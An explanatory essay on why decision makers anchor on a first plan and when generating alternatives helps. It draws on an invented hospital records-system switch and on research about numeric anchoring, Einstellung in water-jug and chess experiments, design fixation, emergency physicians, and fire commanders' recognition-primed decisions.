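# Anchoring on a first plan, and generating alternatives before a high-stakes decision

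## Why acting on the first plan can go wrong

People who face a serious decision often settle on the first plan that looks workable and put their effort into refining it. Psychologists, management researchers and decision analysts (specialists in formal methods for choosing under uncertainty) have studied this habit for decades and proposed procedures to counter it: listing other plans, comparing them in a table, imagining that the plan has already failed, appointing a critic, and deciding in advance what conditions would make them stop. Some of these procedures have better evidence than others, and the habit does little harm in some situations.

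Suppose a hospital with twenty wards learns that the supplier of its electronic records system will stop providing repairs and security updates in nine months. The head of information technology proposes buying a new system and switching all twenty wards to it in one weekend. The management committee likes the plan because it is simple and meets the deadline, and by the second meeting the members are discussing which weekend to choose.

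The weekend switch is the hospital's first plan, meaning the first course of action someone proposed that looked workable. An alternative is a different course of action that could meet the same objectives, such as moving the wards over in groups or paying the old supplier for another year of support. Switching on another weekend is only a variant of the first plan. Premature commitment means settling on a plan before finding and comparing the alternatives that are worth the time and effort. The hospital has nine months, so some alternatives may not be worth searching for.

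The hospital is invented, but real health systems face the same choice and disagree about it. Epic, an American supplier of records systems, encourages customers to switch everywhere on one date. Its founder, Judy Faulkner, said the company used to think slow installation was best, but found that it left staff with too many temporary arrangements (Becker's Hospital Review, *‘Rip the Band-Aid off’*, 2025). Mount Nittany Health, which runs a single hospital, chose one date. UPMC, a Pittsburgh system with 40 hospitals, judged that too risky for patients and is switching in waves. Intermountain Health weighed both options at length, then moved 33 hospitals in one day in September 2025. The new system had stabilised three months later, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Inside Intermountain’s bold, one-day Epic transition*.

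Going in stages doesn't guarantee success either. The US Department of Veterans Affairs rolled out its new system in waves, then largely halted the project for years while it fixed errors (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*). So the committee's first plan may well be the right one, but the committee can't know that because it has nothing to compare the plan with.

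### What makes the decision high-stakes

*High Stakes Decision Making* (Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues, 2002) defines high-stakes decisions by two properties: a possible large loss, financial or emotional, and great difficulty reversing the choice. The hospital's decision has both. *Transitioning from One Electronic Health Record to Another* (Miake-Lye, Cogan and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 40 publications on hospitals and clinics that changed systems. At one large academic health system, reports of medication problems in children's care rose fivefold after the switch and took three months to come back down. Reversing the switch would also be hard. Once twenty wards have entered a week of drug orders in the new system, the hospital would have to transfer those orders to an old system that its maker is about to abandon.

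Ronald Howard of Stanford University, who gave decision analysis its name, defined a decision as an irrevocable allocation of resources, and the textbook chapter *Introduction to Decision Analysis* adopts his definition. By this definition, the committee decides when it signs the contract or waits so long that the other possibilities lapse. Until then, a search for alternatives can still change what it decides, even if its members have already nodded at the proposal.

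People also learn slowly from decisions of this kind. Kunreuther and colleagues point out that life offers few chances to practise them and that feedback is "sparse and censored". Censored here means that people see the results of the option they took but not what would have followed from the others. The feedback can also mislead. In an earthquake simulation they describe, participants whose protective spending did no good blamed the continuing damage on having spent too little. When the spending did work, participants took the absence of damage as a sign that earthquakes were not very dangerous.

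The records studies show how long it can take for the effects of a decision to become clear. When Intermountain changed systems earlier, emergency waiting times rose at once and took about a year to recover, Miake-Lye and colleagues report. Visits by new patients were still below their old level when the study ended. A committee that judged the switch after a month would have seen the longer waits but not the recovery.

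Kunreuther and colleagues conclude from some forty years of research that the prospect of a catastrophic error does little to make people drop their rules of thumb.

The options a committee considers also limit how good its choice can be. In *Smart Choices*, the decision analysts John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa write that "your chosen alternative can be no better than the best of the lot" (quoted in a summary by the training company Admired Leadership, 2024). If the committee considers only the weekend switch, the best it can get is the weekend switch, carried out well. If S is the set of options the committee considers and v(x) is the true worth of option x, the choice cannot be worth more than the largest v(x) in S. Adding an option can raise that maximum and never lowers it. The committee may still not choose the best option, because it works from estimates of v, which can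 be wrong.

### Four problems that people run together

People commonly use "anchoring" to mean almost any attachment to a first idea. This lumps together four different problems, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another.

- Anchoring, in the strict sense, is the pull of a number seen earlier on a later numerical estimate. The new supplier's brochure mentions four hours of training per nurse, and when the committee asks the ward managers a week later how much training their staff will need, they name figures close to four.
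- Fixation on an idea is the tendency of a first idea to shape the ideas that come after it, so that they share its main features. When the chair asks for other plans, members suggest a later weekend, a longer weekend and a weekend with more helpers.
- Failure to look for alternatives means that nobody searches, although a search might turn up something better. The committee spends three meetings on the staff rota for the weekend, and nobody telephones the old supplier to ask what another year of support would cost.
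- Persistence after the start, which researchers call escalation of commitment, means putting more resources into a failing course of action because one has already chosen it. A rehearsal on two wards loses drug orders, and the board keeps the date because it has already paid for the training.

Hiding the brochure might free the ward managers' estimates from the number four, but the committee would still have only one plan. A good list of alternatives drawn up in the first month does not help a board that refuses to stop in the eighth. Experiments on each problem have also used quite different tasks, so a strong result about numbers is weak evidence about plans.

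People often fail to look for alternatives because of how they word the question. Soll, Milkman and Payne (2025), in *Outsmart Your Own Biases*, a reprint of a 2015 article for managers, note that managers tend to ask yes-or-no questions. "Should we expand our furniture business into Brazil?" leaves out other countries and options besides expanding. The hospital's committee asked whether to switch over a weekend. Its members could answer that question carefully without ever considering another option.

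Three of the problems (all except anchoring on a number) can turn up in a single project. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) describes an air-conditioning manufacturer that took up another firm's idea for a solar heat pump during an energy crisis. The design needed a heat wheel that would retain moisture and last. The company spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never found one. In that time the chief executive did not try to redesign the pump without the wheel or look for another efficient way to heat and cool houses. The project ended only when energy became cheaper and the reason for the product disappeared.

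### The claim, and the case against it

Nutt's research directly supports the claim that people make better decisions when they generate and compare alternatives before committing. He collected 356 decisions by senior managers in American and Canadian organisations, interviewed the people involved, classified how they made each decision, and followed each one for two years. In 223 cases, managers began with a ready-made idea or a quick diagnosis and explored the solution it gave them. Managers developed several options in fewer than a fifth of their decisions. Nutt reports a success rate of 70 per cent when they did, compared with 56 per cent when they did not.

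Those figures have two limitations. First, they mainly measure whether the organisation put a decision into practice and kept using it. By that standard, the invented hospital's decision would almost certainly count as a success, because the old system was gone and the wards would still be using the new one two years later, however many hours of work it took. Second, nobody randomly assigned managers to consider one option or several. Those who developed several may have had more time, an easier problem or more cooperative colleagues, any of which could raise the success rate even if the extra options didn't help.

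Nutt's later book, *Why Decisions Fail*, lists "premature commitments" among three basic blunders: decision makers seize the first idea that turns up and can then spend years trying to rescue it. One of his cases resembles the hospital's. An important customer complained to a growing firm about late deliveries and said that a well-run company would have a modern production planning system. A vice president asked the customer whom to hire, and hired that person the same day. The new manager set up a department and imposed the methods of a previous job. Deliveries stayed late because orders were passing through needless layers of management, which the firm could have found by looking at how its orders moved. The case illustrates the mechanism, but Nutt chose it because it went wrong, and a book about failure would leave out firms whose first idea worked.

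Soll and colleagues describe an experiment at Yale that gives more direct evidence of cause and effect. When asked whether they would buy an entertaining film for $14.99, 75 per cent of respondents said yes. When the question also stated that they could keep the money for other purchases, 55 per cent said yes. Naming an alternative that everyone already had changed many answers, though not necessarily for the better.

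The opposing view is that an experienced person's first plan is usually good and that searching for others wastes time. Studies of experts at work, including fire commanders, give this view serious support. The hospital's head of information technology, for example, may have been through two such changes already, and her plan for a weekend switch agrees with what a large supplier says it learned from many customers. Each week the committee spends on other ideas leaves one less for testing and training, and a rushed version of the best plan may be worse than a well-prepared version of the second best. Even Soll and colleagues, who advocate a wider search, say that endless possibilities can be as debilitating as too few, and they suggest about three options as a rule of thumb.

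Much of the disagreement depends on whether the person with the first plan has made many similar decisions and learned promptly how they turned out. Kunreuther and colleagues describe high-stakes decisions as mostly ones where nobody has that experience. The hospital's case is slightly different, because it may change its records system only once in many years, while the supplier may handle such a change every month. People facing a decision that is new to them can sometimes ask someone for whom it is routine.

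### A good decision and a good outcome

Suppose the committee goes ahead without considering anything else, and the weekend passes calmly. Decision analysts would say that the calm weekend does not show whether the committee decided well. A good decision makes sensible use of what people knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they chose, while a good outcome is a result they like. Chance also affects the outcome, so a careless choice can turn out well and a careful one badly. Howard told Stanford Engineering that nobody can rate a decision by the result that follows it.

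Most people accept that a decision should be judged by what was known when it was made, but then let the outcome affect their judgment. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each one, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. The students gave the decision an average rating of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both cases.

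The original experiment had only twenty students, and each of them saw both versions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues registered their method in advance and repeated the experiment online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). The gap was large, between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations, and appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count.

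Baron and Hershey accept two legitimate uses of outcomes. Someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably treat a bad result as a first hint of a bad decision. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions. A hospital that changes its records system once has no such series to learn from.

This makes the procedures hard to test. If Nutt's percentages were exactly right, a hospital that compares several plans would succeed 70 times in 100, and one that takes its first plan would succeed 56 times. If we picked one hospital of each kind at random, both would succeed or both would fail about half the time. The hospital that compared plans would do better in roughly 31 pairs out of 100, and the other would do better in 17. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, a researcher would need about 185 decisions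 of each kind, all with some agreed measure of success.

One large study compared hospitals that had moved all inpatient care to a new records system in a single day with other hospitals nearby. Harvard Medical School's *Allaying Fears* reports that deaths, readmissions and safety incidents were no worse at the hospitals that switched. But results varied widely among those 17 hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Study*, so a manager who looked at only one of them might have drawn a very different conclusion. The study did not compare one-day switches with gradual ones or examine how many plans each hospital had considered. Miake-Lye and colleagues found that the wider literature was mostly descriptive and not designed to help other hospitals choose.

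Researchers who test a decision procedure tend to use measures that are much easier to collect than outcomes, such as how many alternatives people list, how many risks they spot, or how judges who do not know the outcome rate the final plan. How closely these measures track the quality of the choice varies from one procedure to the next.

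## Evidence that people stay with their first idea

Of the four problems, psychologists know most about how a number shifts a later estimate toward it, the problem least like choosing a plan. They have less evidence about how people stay with a first solution or idea, but that evidence comes from tasks closer to what the hospital's committee does when it hears about the weekend switch and stops looking for other plans.

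### Anchoring on numbers

The usual experiment has two steps. In the best-known version, published in 1974, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations member countries that are in Africa was higher or lower than a given number, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who started with a high number gave higher estimates than people who started with a low one.

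*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, pools 2,601 measurements of the effect from earlier studies. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within a group. If answers follow bell curves, an effect of this size means that a random person given a high number first will make a higher estimate than a random person given a low number first about 72 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no effect.

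Journals favour striking results, so an average of published studies tends to overstate an effect. The pooled studies show extensive bias of this kind, but the anchoring effect remains large after correction. About 94 per cent of the variation among the results reflects real differences between studies rather than chance differences in who took part. The effect shrinks or disappears when people happen to see a number without comparing it with anything, when the number measures something else, or when it is random. A room number on the door probably has little effect on the ward managers' estimates of training time, but the four hours given in the supplier's brochure is likely to have more.

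Pooled studies differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell what strengthens the effect. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* addresses this with one large experiment on 1,968 people, using an analysis the researchers fixed in advance. Anchoring grew when people had to keep something else in mind and when the anchoring number was more extreme. It shrank when the number was less informative about the right answer, when the researchers used a technique meant to counter it, and among people who felt they knew the subject. Incentives made little or no difference, although older studies had suggested they reduce the effect.

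Even these results need some caution. Röseler (2024) reports three replications of influential experiments, with 657 people in all. The anchoring effect readily appeared again, but neither a mental load nor a warning about anchoring changed its size.

Moving towards a number isn't always a mistake, either. The supplier has trained many nurses, so a ward manager who knows nothing else about the new system should give the supplier's figure of four hours some weight. It becomes a mistake when managers stay near four hours even though they know that half their nurses work nights and have never used anything like the new system.

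### Why numbers pull, and why a number is not a plan

The oldest explanation is insufficient adjustment. Someone guessing the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, know the answer must be lower, and work downwards in steps until a figure seems plausible. Because a range of figures around the truth seems plausible, a person who stops at the first one stops too near the starting point.

If that is right, people with less time should take fewer steps and end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, which reports four studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that the true length was above or below a given figure, which was about half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 kilometres longer when the figure was too high. One group had a time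 limit and finished in less than half the time the others took, but anchoring was not significantly stronger in that group. The group did not report feeling more rushed, which weakens the test. None of the other three studies found an effect of time either, but in two of the four, which used unusual ways of answering, anchoring disappeared.

A rival account, selective accessibility, attributes the effect to the facts that the comparison brings to mind. To decide whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres, people first consider whether it might be that long. This makes them think of facts that fit a long river, and they base their estimate on those facts. The theory was popular, but Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, repeated one of its central experiments and did not get the original result. *Anchoring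 Revisited* also describes a search for the slanted testing that the theory predicts, which found none in the expected direction. But *Anchoring-Based Causal Design (ABCD)* (2025) reports two findings that fit the theory: anchors changed what people believed about the particular subject, and the change was more than momentary.

A simpler idea, numeric priming, is that any number makes nearby numbers come to mind more easily, whatever it refers to. Results for numbers that people merely happen to see are weak, which counts against this idea.

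Two newer accounts concern how far people adjust from an anchor. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* describes 11 experiments in which 3,552 adults estimated quantities such as hotel prices and the number of dots in a picture. For larger quantities, people's judgments were less precise, a wider range of answers seemed plausible, and the anchor had a stronger effect. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) attributes part of the effect to people's reluctance to make adjustments that look extreme. The researchers used the last digit of each participant's phone number, an openly arbitrary method, to vary how extreme an adjustment looked.

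The metastudy's results fit adjustment and noise best, and selective accessibility less well. The effect is very dependable, but psychologists don't agree on how to explain it, so it is risky to assume it applies to other kinds of thinking.

Plans also differ from numerical estimates. An experimenter can measure how far an anchor has moved an estimate along a scale, but there is no halfway point between switching twenty wards in a weekend and paying the old supplier for another year. To learn how often people overlook a better plan, we need tasks in which they search for a solution and may not find it.

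### Luchins's water jugs

In 1942 the American psychologist Abraham Luchins gave people arithmetic puzzles about jugs of water. In one, described in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014), the task is to measure out exactly 100 units using three jugs that hold 21, 127 and 3 units. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jug, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jug once and the 3-unit jug twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100). The same steps solved the next several puzzles.

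The next puzzle had jugs of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20. The practised method still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but so does filling the 23-unit jug and pouring off 3. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet report in *Inflexibility of Experts* that more than 80 per cent of the people who had done the practice puzzles used the long method and missed the short one.

That alone did no harm, because the long method still gave the right answer with a few extra pourings. Luchins's next puzzle is stronger evidence, because the short method solved it and the long one did not. The jugs held 28, 76 and 3 units and the target was 25. The long method leaves 42, while 28 − 3 gives 25. In the practised group, 64 per cent failed, compared with 5 per cent of a group that had skipped the five practice puzzles. Many of the practised people declared the puzzle impossible.

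Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set. A familiar solution comes to mind first and prevents people from finding a better one. The jug puzzles show this cleanly because the two groups differed only in what they had just practised. But the effect is created artificially, since people who have just solved five puzzles the same way learn to expect that the sixth will have the same solution. A few minutes of practice also doesn't make anyone an expert.

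### Chess players who had already found a good move

Chess lets researchers study people who have years of experience and whose skill is rated. In 1990, Pertti Saariluoma adapted the jug design to chess. He gave 12 players four problems that they could solve by smothered mate, a famous sequence in which a player gives up the queen so that an enemy piece blocks its own king's escape. In the next problem, smothered mate still worked but there were two shorter wins, and ten of the 12 players missed both.

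In another of Saariluoma's experiments, six players saw positions with a familiar good solution and a less familiar better one, and 11 per cent of their answers were the better one. A matched group saw almost the same positions, with one piece moved so that the familiar solution failed, and gave the better solution 69 per cent of the time. But Saariluoma had asked for checkmate as fast as possible, which gave players little reason to look further, and few of them were strong. He also didn't check whether the players who missed the better solution could have found it under any conditions.

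Bilalić and colleagues dealt with each of these weaknesses. They showed strong players a position that could be won by smothered mate in five moves or by a less familiar mate in three. They asked for the shortest win, set no time limit, and had the players think aloud. Anyone who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out smothered mate. Weaker players saw only this second position.

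| Players | Standard deviations above the average player | Found the three-move mate, smothered mate also possible | Found the three-move mate, smothered mate ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| International masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | not tested | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | not tested | 0% |

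To measure how much the familiar solution hurt performance, the researchers looked for weaker players who did about as well without it. International masters with both solutions available (50 per cent) did about as well as Class A players with only one (63 per cent), and masters (18 per cent) did about as well as Class B players (13 per cent). In both comparisons, the groups differed by three standard deviations in playing strength, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

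The figure of three standard deviations is rough, because the three classes of weaker players had only 24 members in total and one player's result could change a percentage by about ten points. Candidate masters matched Class C players only because both groups scored zero, and far weaker players would have scored zero too. But a second experiment, which used four other positions and the more natural instruction to find the best move, gave similar results, and no group scored zero. The strongest group found 92 per cent of the better moves, masters 69 per cent and candidate masters 35 per cent. The players three standard deviations below them, who saw no familiar alternative, found 91, 66 and 47 per cent.

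Stronger players were less likely to stay with their first idea. All the grandmasters (the highest rank in chess) found the three-move mate, even though they too noticed the smothered mate first. They didn't search longer than the others, taking a median of seven more seconds to find the shorter win, while the players who never found it gave up after eight or nine. All the players had unlimited time and looked for something better, but hardly any looked for more than ten seconds. The difficulty of the better solution also mattered. In a fifth position in the second experiment, the best move was easier to find, and every candidate master found it.

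Bilalić and colleagues showed both solutions to 12 expert players and asked how many players of each rank would find the shorter mate. The experts guessed 86 per cent of international masters, 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters, but the actual figures were 50, 18 and zero. An alternative looks obvious once somebody has pointed it out, so people who later review a committee's decision will tend to overestimate how easily the committee could have found the better plan.

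Their third experiment suggests that people can get stuck on rejecting an idea as well as on a solution. Twelve specialists in one line of play saw a position in which a well-known plan was right. They then saw a position with one piece moved, where the same plan was wrong, and all of them correctly rejected it. In the last position that piece was still in the awkward place, but other changes had made the plan good again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and everyone else failed. Most of the players mentioned the plan and dismissed it. Similarly, a hospital board that was right to turn down a gradual switch ten years ago, because the old and new systems could not exchange drug orders, may turn it down again without asking whether the systems can do so now.

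Chess players who missed a quick mate said that they had been looking for something better than the familiar solution, and they seem to have believed it. *Why good thoughts block better ones*, a 2008 article in *Cognition*, reports that eye-movement recordings showed players still looking at the squares of the familiar solution while they said they were searching for another. When Bilalić and McLeod told the players that the quick mate had been there all along, the players were shocked. One insisted that it must have been a different problem: "I would have noticed such a simple solution."

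In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain this as a loop. The first idea directs attention to whatever bears on it, so what people notice mostly fits the idea. This makes the idea look better and gives them less reason to look elsewhere. The researchers propose that the same loop lies behind many other errors, such as scientists' neglect of results that don't suit their theories, but their eye-movement evidence comes from small groups of chess players looking at one kind of position.

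The familiar solution continued to slow players down even after it was no longer possible. Players who had first struggled with a position that allowed both solutions needed 78 seconds to find the three-move mate once smothered mate was impossible. Comparable players who had never seen the board before needed 37. If the same holds for committees, removing the weekend switch from the list would not fully undo the effect of having heard of it.

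### Why an adequate plan blocks more than a bad one

In all these positions the familiar move was good. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested what happens when it is bad. They recruited 17 experts and 17 novices from clubs and online forums and gave each player up to three minutes to choose the best move in each of 12 positions. Eight of the positions were there to disguise the purpose of the experiment. The other four seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but the checkmate did not work and the best move was elsewhere.

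In one of the four positions, the familiar-looking move left the player better off, although another move was stronger. Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the familiar-looking move. In the other three positions, that kind of move was a blunder. No expert played it, and most of the novices avoided it.

The eye movements followed the same pattern. Experts and novices both looked at the tempting corner almost at once, the experts within about half a second on average. Those who settled for the adequate move kept looking there until the end, while the nine experts who found the best move gradually looked away. When the tempting move was a blunder, both groups looked away.

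Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players knew they had to find something else once they worked out that the blunder lost material. The adequate move gave them no such feedback. Some of those who chose it wrongly believed that it led to checkmate, but others thought, correctly, that it improved their position.

So a good first plan does more than a bad one to keep people from finding a better one. If the head of information technology had proposed switching all twenty wards without training anyone, a ward sister would have objected within minutes, and the committee would have had to think again. Nobody at the meeting can point to anything wrong with the weekend switch, so nothing prompts them to telephone the old supplier.

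The evidence for that inference is limited, because only one position had an adequate move, three had blunders, and the positions differed in other respects. The earlier studies support it indirectly, since moving a single piece to spoil the familiar solution was enough for players to see the better one. The experimenters also chose positions in which a better move existed, so they measured how often people miss a better solution, not how often one exists. A committee that settles for a good plan loses only the difference between that plan and the best one, which may be small.

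### Designers and the examples they copy

A committee has to invent its options rather than choose from a finished set of moves, so its task is more like a designer's. Designers can have a similar problem, which researchers call design fixation. People who are shown an example and asked for new designs copy features of the example, including its faults.

In the original experiments, published in 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked designers for ideas for a bicycle rack to fit on a car, a measuring cup for blind people and a disposable coffee cup that would not spill. Some designers also received a picture of an existing solution, in which the researchers had deliberately included faults, such as features that contradicted the instructions. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly recount in *Computer-based ‘mental set’ tasks* that the designers who had seen the picture tended to repeat its features,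 even when the instructions told them to avoid particular ones.

Copying an example's faults is hard to defend, but later studies showed that copying in general can help. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, pooled 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced ideas from fewer categories, and more of their ideas resembled the examples, as one would expect from fixation. But their ideas were also more novel, and the more closely people copied, the better their solutions tended to be. The benefits were greater when people saw fewer and less common examples. Sio and colleagues think that an unusual example leads people to explore one remote type of solution in depth instead of switching between types.

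The link between copying and quality is a correlation, and part of it may arise because good examples are worth copying. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that narrowness is a failure. A committee that has heard about the weekend switch will probably list fewer kinds of plan, but its plans may be better because the members have thought harder about one kind. However, the committee loses the chance of a good plan of another kind. How much that matters depends on whether such a plan exists, which no one can learn by counting categories.

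Measurement is a weak point in this research. Design problems have no single right answer, so researchers count ideas and have judges score novelty or feasibility, and different teams use different scales. *Inspiration and fixation* reviews 25 studies with a similar approach and reports that their methods and results vary greatly.

Neroni and colleagues tried to avoid relying on judges. They had engineers at Cambridge design ten railway bridges in a computer game, each as cheaply as possible, and analysed 36 engineers' results. Five of the bridges would stand only if they used every available support point. Four could be built either with all the points or, more cheaply, without some of them. For the remaining bridge, a design that used every point went over budget. The experiment has the same structure as Luchins's jug problems, and the computer could calculate exactly how much a participant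 had overspent. Engineers who had got into the habit of using every support point missed the cheaper designs and worked less efficiently.

The bridge case is closer to the later stages of a project, when the general idea is fixed and people are working out the details. A hospital that has opted for a weekend switch faces dozens of such choices, and its staff may make many of them out of habit from the last project.

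### A diagnosis named before the doctor arrives

Almost all of this evidence comes from puzzles, games and exercises in which little was at stake. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023) looked for the same tendency in ordinary hospital records. They studied 108,019 visits to emergency departments run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs between 2011 and 2018. All the patients had a diagnosis of heart failure and had come in short of breath.

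Heart failure often causes breathlessness. A pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, also causes it, and is much rarer but dangerous if doctors miss it. Before the doctor sees the patient, a triage nurse types a short reason for the visit. This note mentioned heart failure in 4.1 per cent of visits and otherwise gave only something like "shortness of breath". The doctor could find the heart failure in the patient's record either way, so mentioning it in the note added little information and mainly put one explanation first.

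Ly and colleagues compared the two groups after adjusting for age, sex, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen, the severity of the heart failure and other factors. They also compared visits to the same doctor, so that differences in doctors' caution would not distort the result.

| Adjusted result | Note mentioned heart failure | Note did not |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor ordered a test for a clot | 8.8% | 13.4% |
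| Average time to that test, where ordered | 90 minutes | 75 minutes |
| Doctor ordered a blood test for worsening heart failure | 78.0% | 71.1% |
| Clot diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% |
| Clot diagnosed within 30 days, including the first visit | 1.2% | 1.1% |

Reading "heart failure" in a patient's note led doctors to test for a clot about a third less often and to look harder for signs of heart failure. Within 30 days, though, clots had been found at nearly the same rate whether or not the note mentioned heart failure.

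Nurses don't mention heart failure at random. The patients whose notes mentioned it had more severe heart failure and fewer of the usual warning signs of a clot, so doctors might have had good reason to test them less. The 30-day figures are the best evidence against this explanation. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the low end of the confidence interval, the clot rate in this group would be only about a fifth lower, which would not justify a third fewer tests. This assumes that the clots found within 30 days were already there at the first visit, but some may have formed later.

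The researchers also could not rule out that patients who told the nurse "it's my heart again" said the same to the doctor. In that case, the patient's account, rather than the typed note, influenced the doctor. This distinction hardly matters for a committee, because either way someone offered an explanation early and the expert looked less hard for others. Nurses may also have noticed things, such as swollen legs, that never reached the data.

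Doctors and medical researchers call this anchoring, but it doesn't involve a number, and it is more like the chess players' trouble than the river-length example. The doctors had an explanation that was usually right and no evidence in front of them that it was wrong. As with the hospital committee, but unlike in the chess studies, the first idea came from somebody else.

The effect was modest: 46 fewer tests and one to two fewer clots diagnosed during the visit per 1,000 visits with heart failure in the note. Ly and colleagues expect that anchoring accounts for only a small part of all delayed clot diagnoses, and they do not know whether the delay harmed anyone.

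## When the first plan is good enough

The chess and water-jug experiments used problems that had a better answer than the familiar one. In ordinary work, an experienced person's first idea may already be the best, and searching further can waste time and lead them to choose a worse one. The evidence for this comes mostly from people who act fast in situations they know well, such as fire commanders, ball players and chess masters.

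### How fire commanders decide

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes interviews held in 1985 with 26 American fire officers, who had 23 years of experience on average. Each officer described a difficult incident from start to finish. The interviewers then went back over each account, looking for moments when the officer could have acted differently, and found 156 in total.

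In 127 of the 156 decisions Klein and colleagues studied, the officer recognised a familiar kind of situation and did the usual thing, unaware of any other option. The officers compared options in only 18 decisions, and in the remaining 11 they had to invent one. Most decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had expected officers in a hurry to compare just two options instead of a full list, and had thought even this a radical suggestion.

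The researchers called the usual pattern a recognition-primed decision. It goes like this:

1. The commander recognises the situation as a typical one, from cues such as the colour of the smoke or a spongy feel to the roof. With the recognition come a goal and some expectations about what will happen next.
2. The usual action for that kind of situation comes to mind, often with another standard action behind it.
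3. If something about the scene is out of the ordinary, the commander imagines carrying out the action here, step by step, and looks for trouble.
4. If the action works in imagination, the commander orders it. If it almost works, the commander adjusts it. If it fails, the commander drops it and imagines the next one.

The commander never puts two options side by side, and the first acceptable one wins.

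One officer went through all of this in under a minute. A semi-conscious woman had jumped from a highway overpass and was hanging face down on the metal supports of a sign, while two firefighters held her arms and legs. The standard harness fastens at the front. The officer pictured his crew turning her over to attach it, which would put everyone in danger, and then attaching it from behind, which would strain her back. A second standard strap had the same problems, and he couldn't think of a simple way to adapt it. Then he remembered the belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders, which would go on easily from behind, and told his crew to use it.

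The belt was made for a sturdy firefighter in a thick coat, and the woman slipped out of it. She fell into the arms of another crew, who had raised a ladder from the road below. The officer realised only afterwards that he could have tied a rope to her wrists. It hadn't occurred to him because fire crews had stopped thinking of ropes as rescue tools.

Experience can also warn a commander that the usual action is wrong. Another officer led a crew into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the source of the fire. The water did not have the effect he expected, and the room was very hot and strangely quiet. He had no idea what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. He attributed his decision to a sixth sense, but Klein and colleagues think he noticed that this fire did not match the hundreds he knew.

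These interviews show that experienced commanders seldom compare options, but not that comparing would have made their decisions worse, because the researchers didn't study whether the decisions were right. The officers spoke from memory, and often could not name another option until an interviewer asked what a foolish beginner might have done. Klein and colleagues offered their model as a hypothesis suggested by the interviews and did not claim to have proved it.

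In one fire in the study, a tank burst at an oil pumping station in the middle of winter and the oil ignited, with flames more than 50 feet high. The fire companies from six small towns had never seen anything like it. The officers compared options or had to invent one in 12 of the 22 decisions from that fire. In the other fires, officers did so in only 17 of 134 decisions. The officers at the oil fire made almost no progress for two days and spent the third planning. The fire took a week to contain, and they succeeded largely because they brought in consultants who had fought fires of that size and saw at once what to do.

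The officers switched to comparing options carefully when a fire was beyond their experience, but this helped them less than finding someone familiar with that kind of fire.

### Taking the first option in sport

Take-the-first is a rule for familiar situations in which people have to think of their own options. A person following it chooses the first option that comes to mind, or one of the first few. Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed it in *Take The First* (2003). They reasoned that a familiar situation brings to mind what has worked in similar ones, with the strongest associations first. If so, options should come to mind from best to worst, and a person who keeps thinking should mostly add worse ones.

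In *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win*, Bennis and Pachur (2011) describe an experiment with teenage players from handball clubs. The players watched a clip of an attack that froze after ten seconds, then named the first move that came to mind for the player with the ball. They had another 45 seconds with the frozen picture to think of more moves, then picked the best of all the moves they had named. Four coaches of professional-level teams rated the moves.

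The coaches judged first moves appropriate much more often than later ones. The players stuck with their first move about 60 per cent of the time, and they would have done better overall if they had always done so. Buszard (2013) also reports that players who named one or two moves made more correct decisions than players who named five or six. This evidence is weaker, because players may well name more moves when they can't see what to do.

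Hepler (2008), in *Decision-Making in Sport*, points out another weakness. The handball players didn't have to name the first move they thought of. They could have silently considered several and named the best one first, which would make first-named moves look good even if the players had thought of other moves before them.

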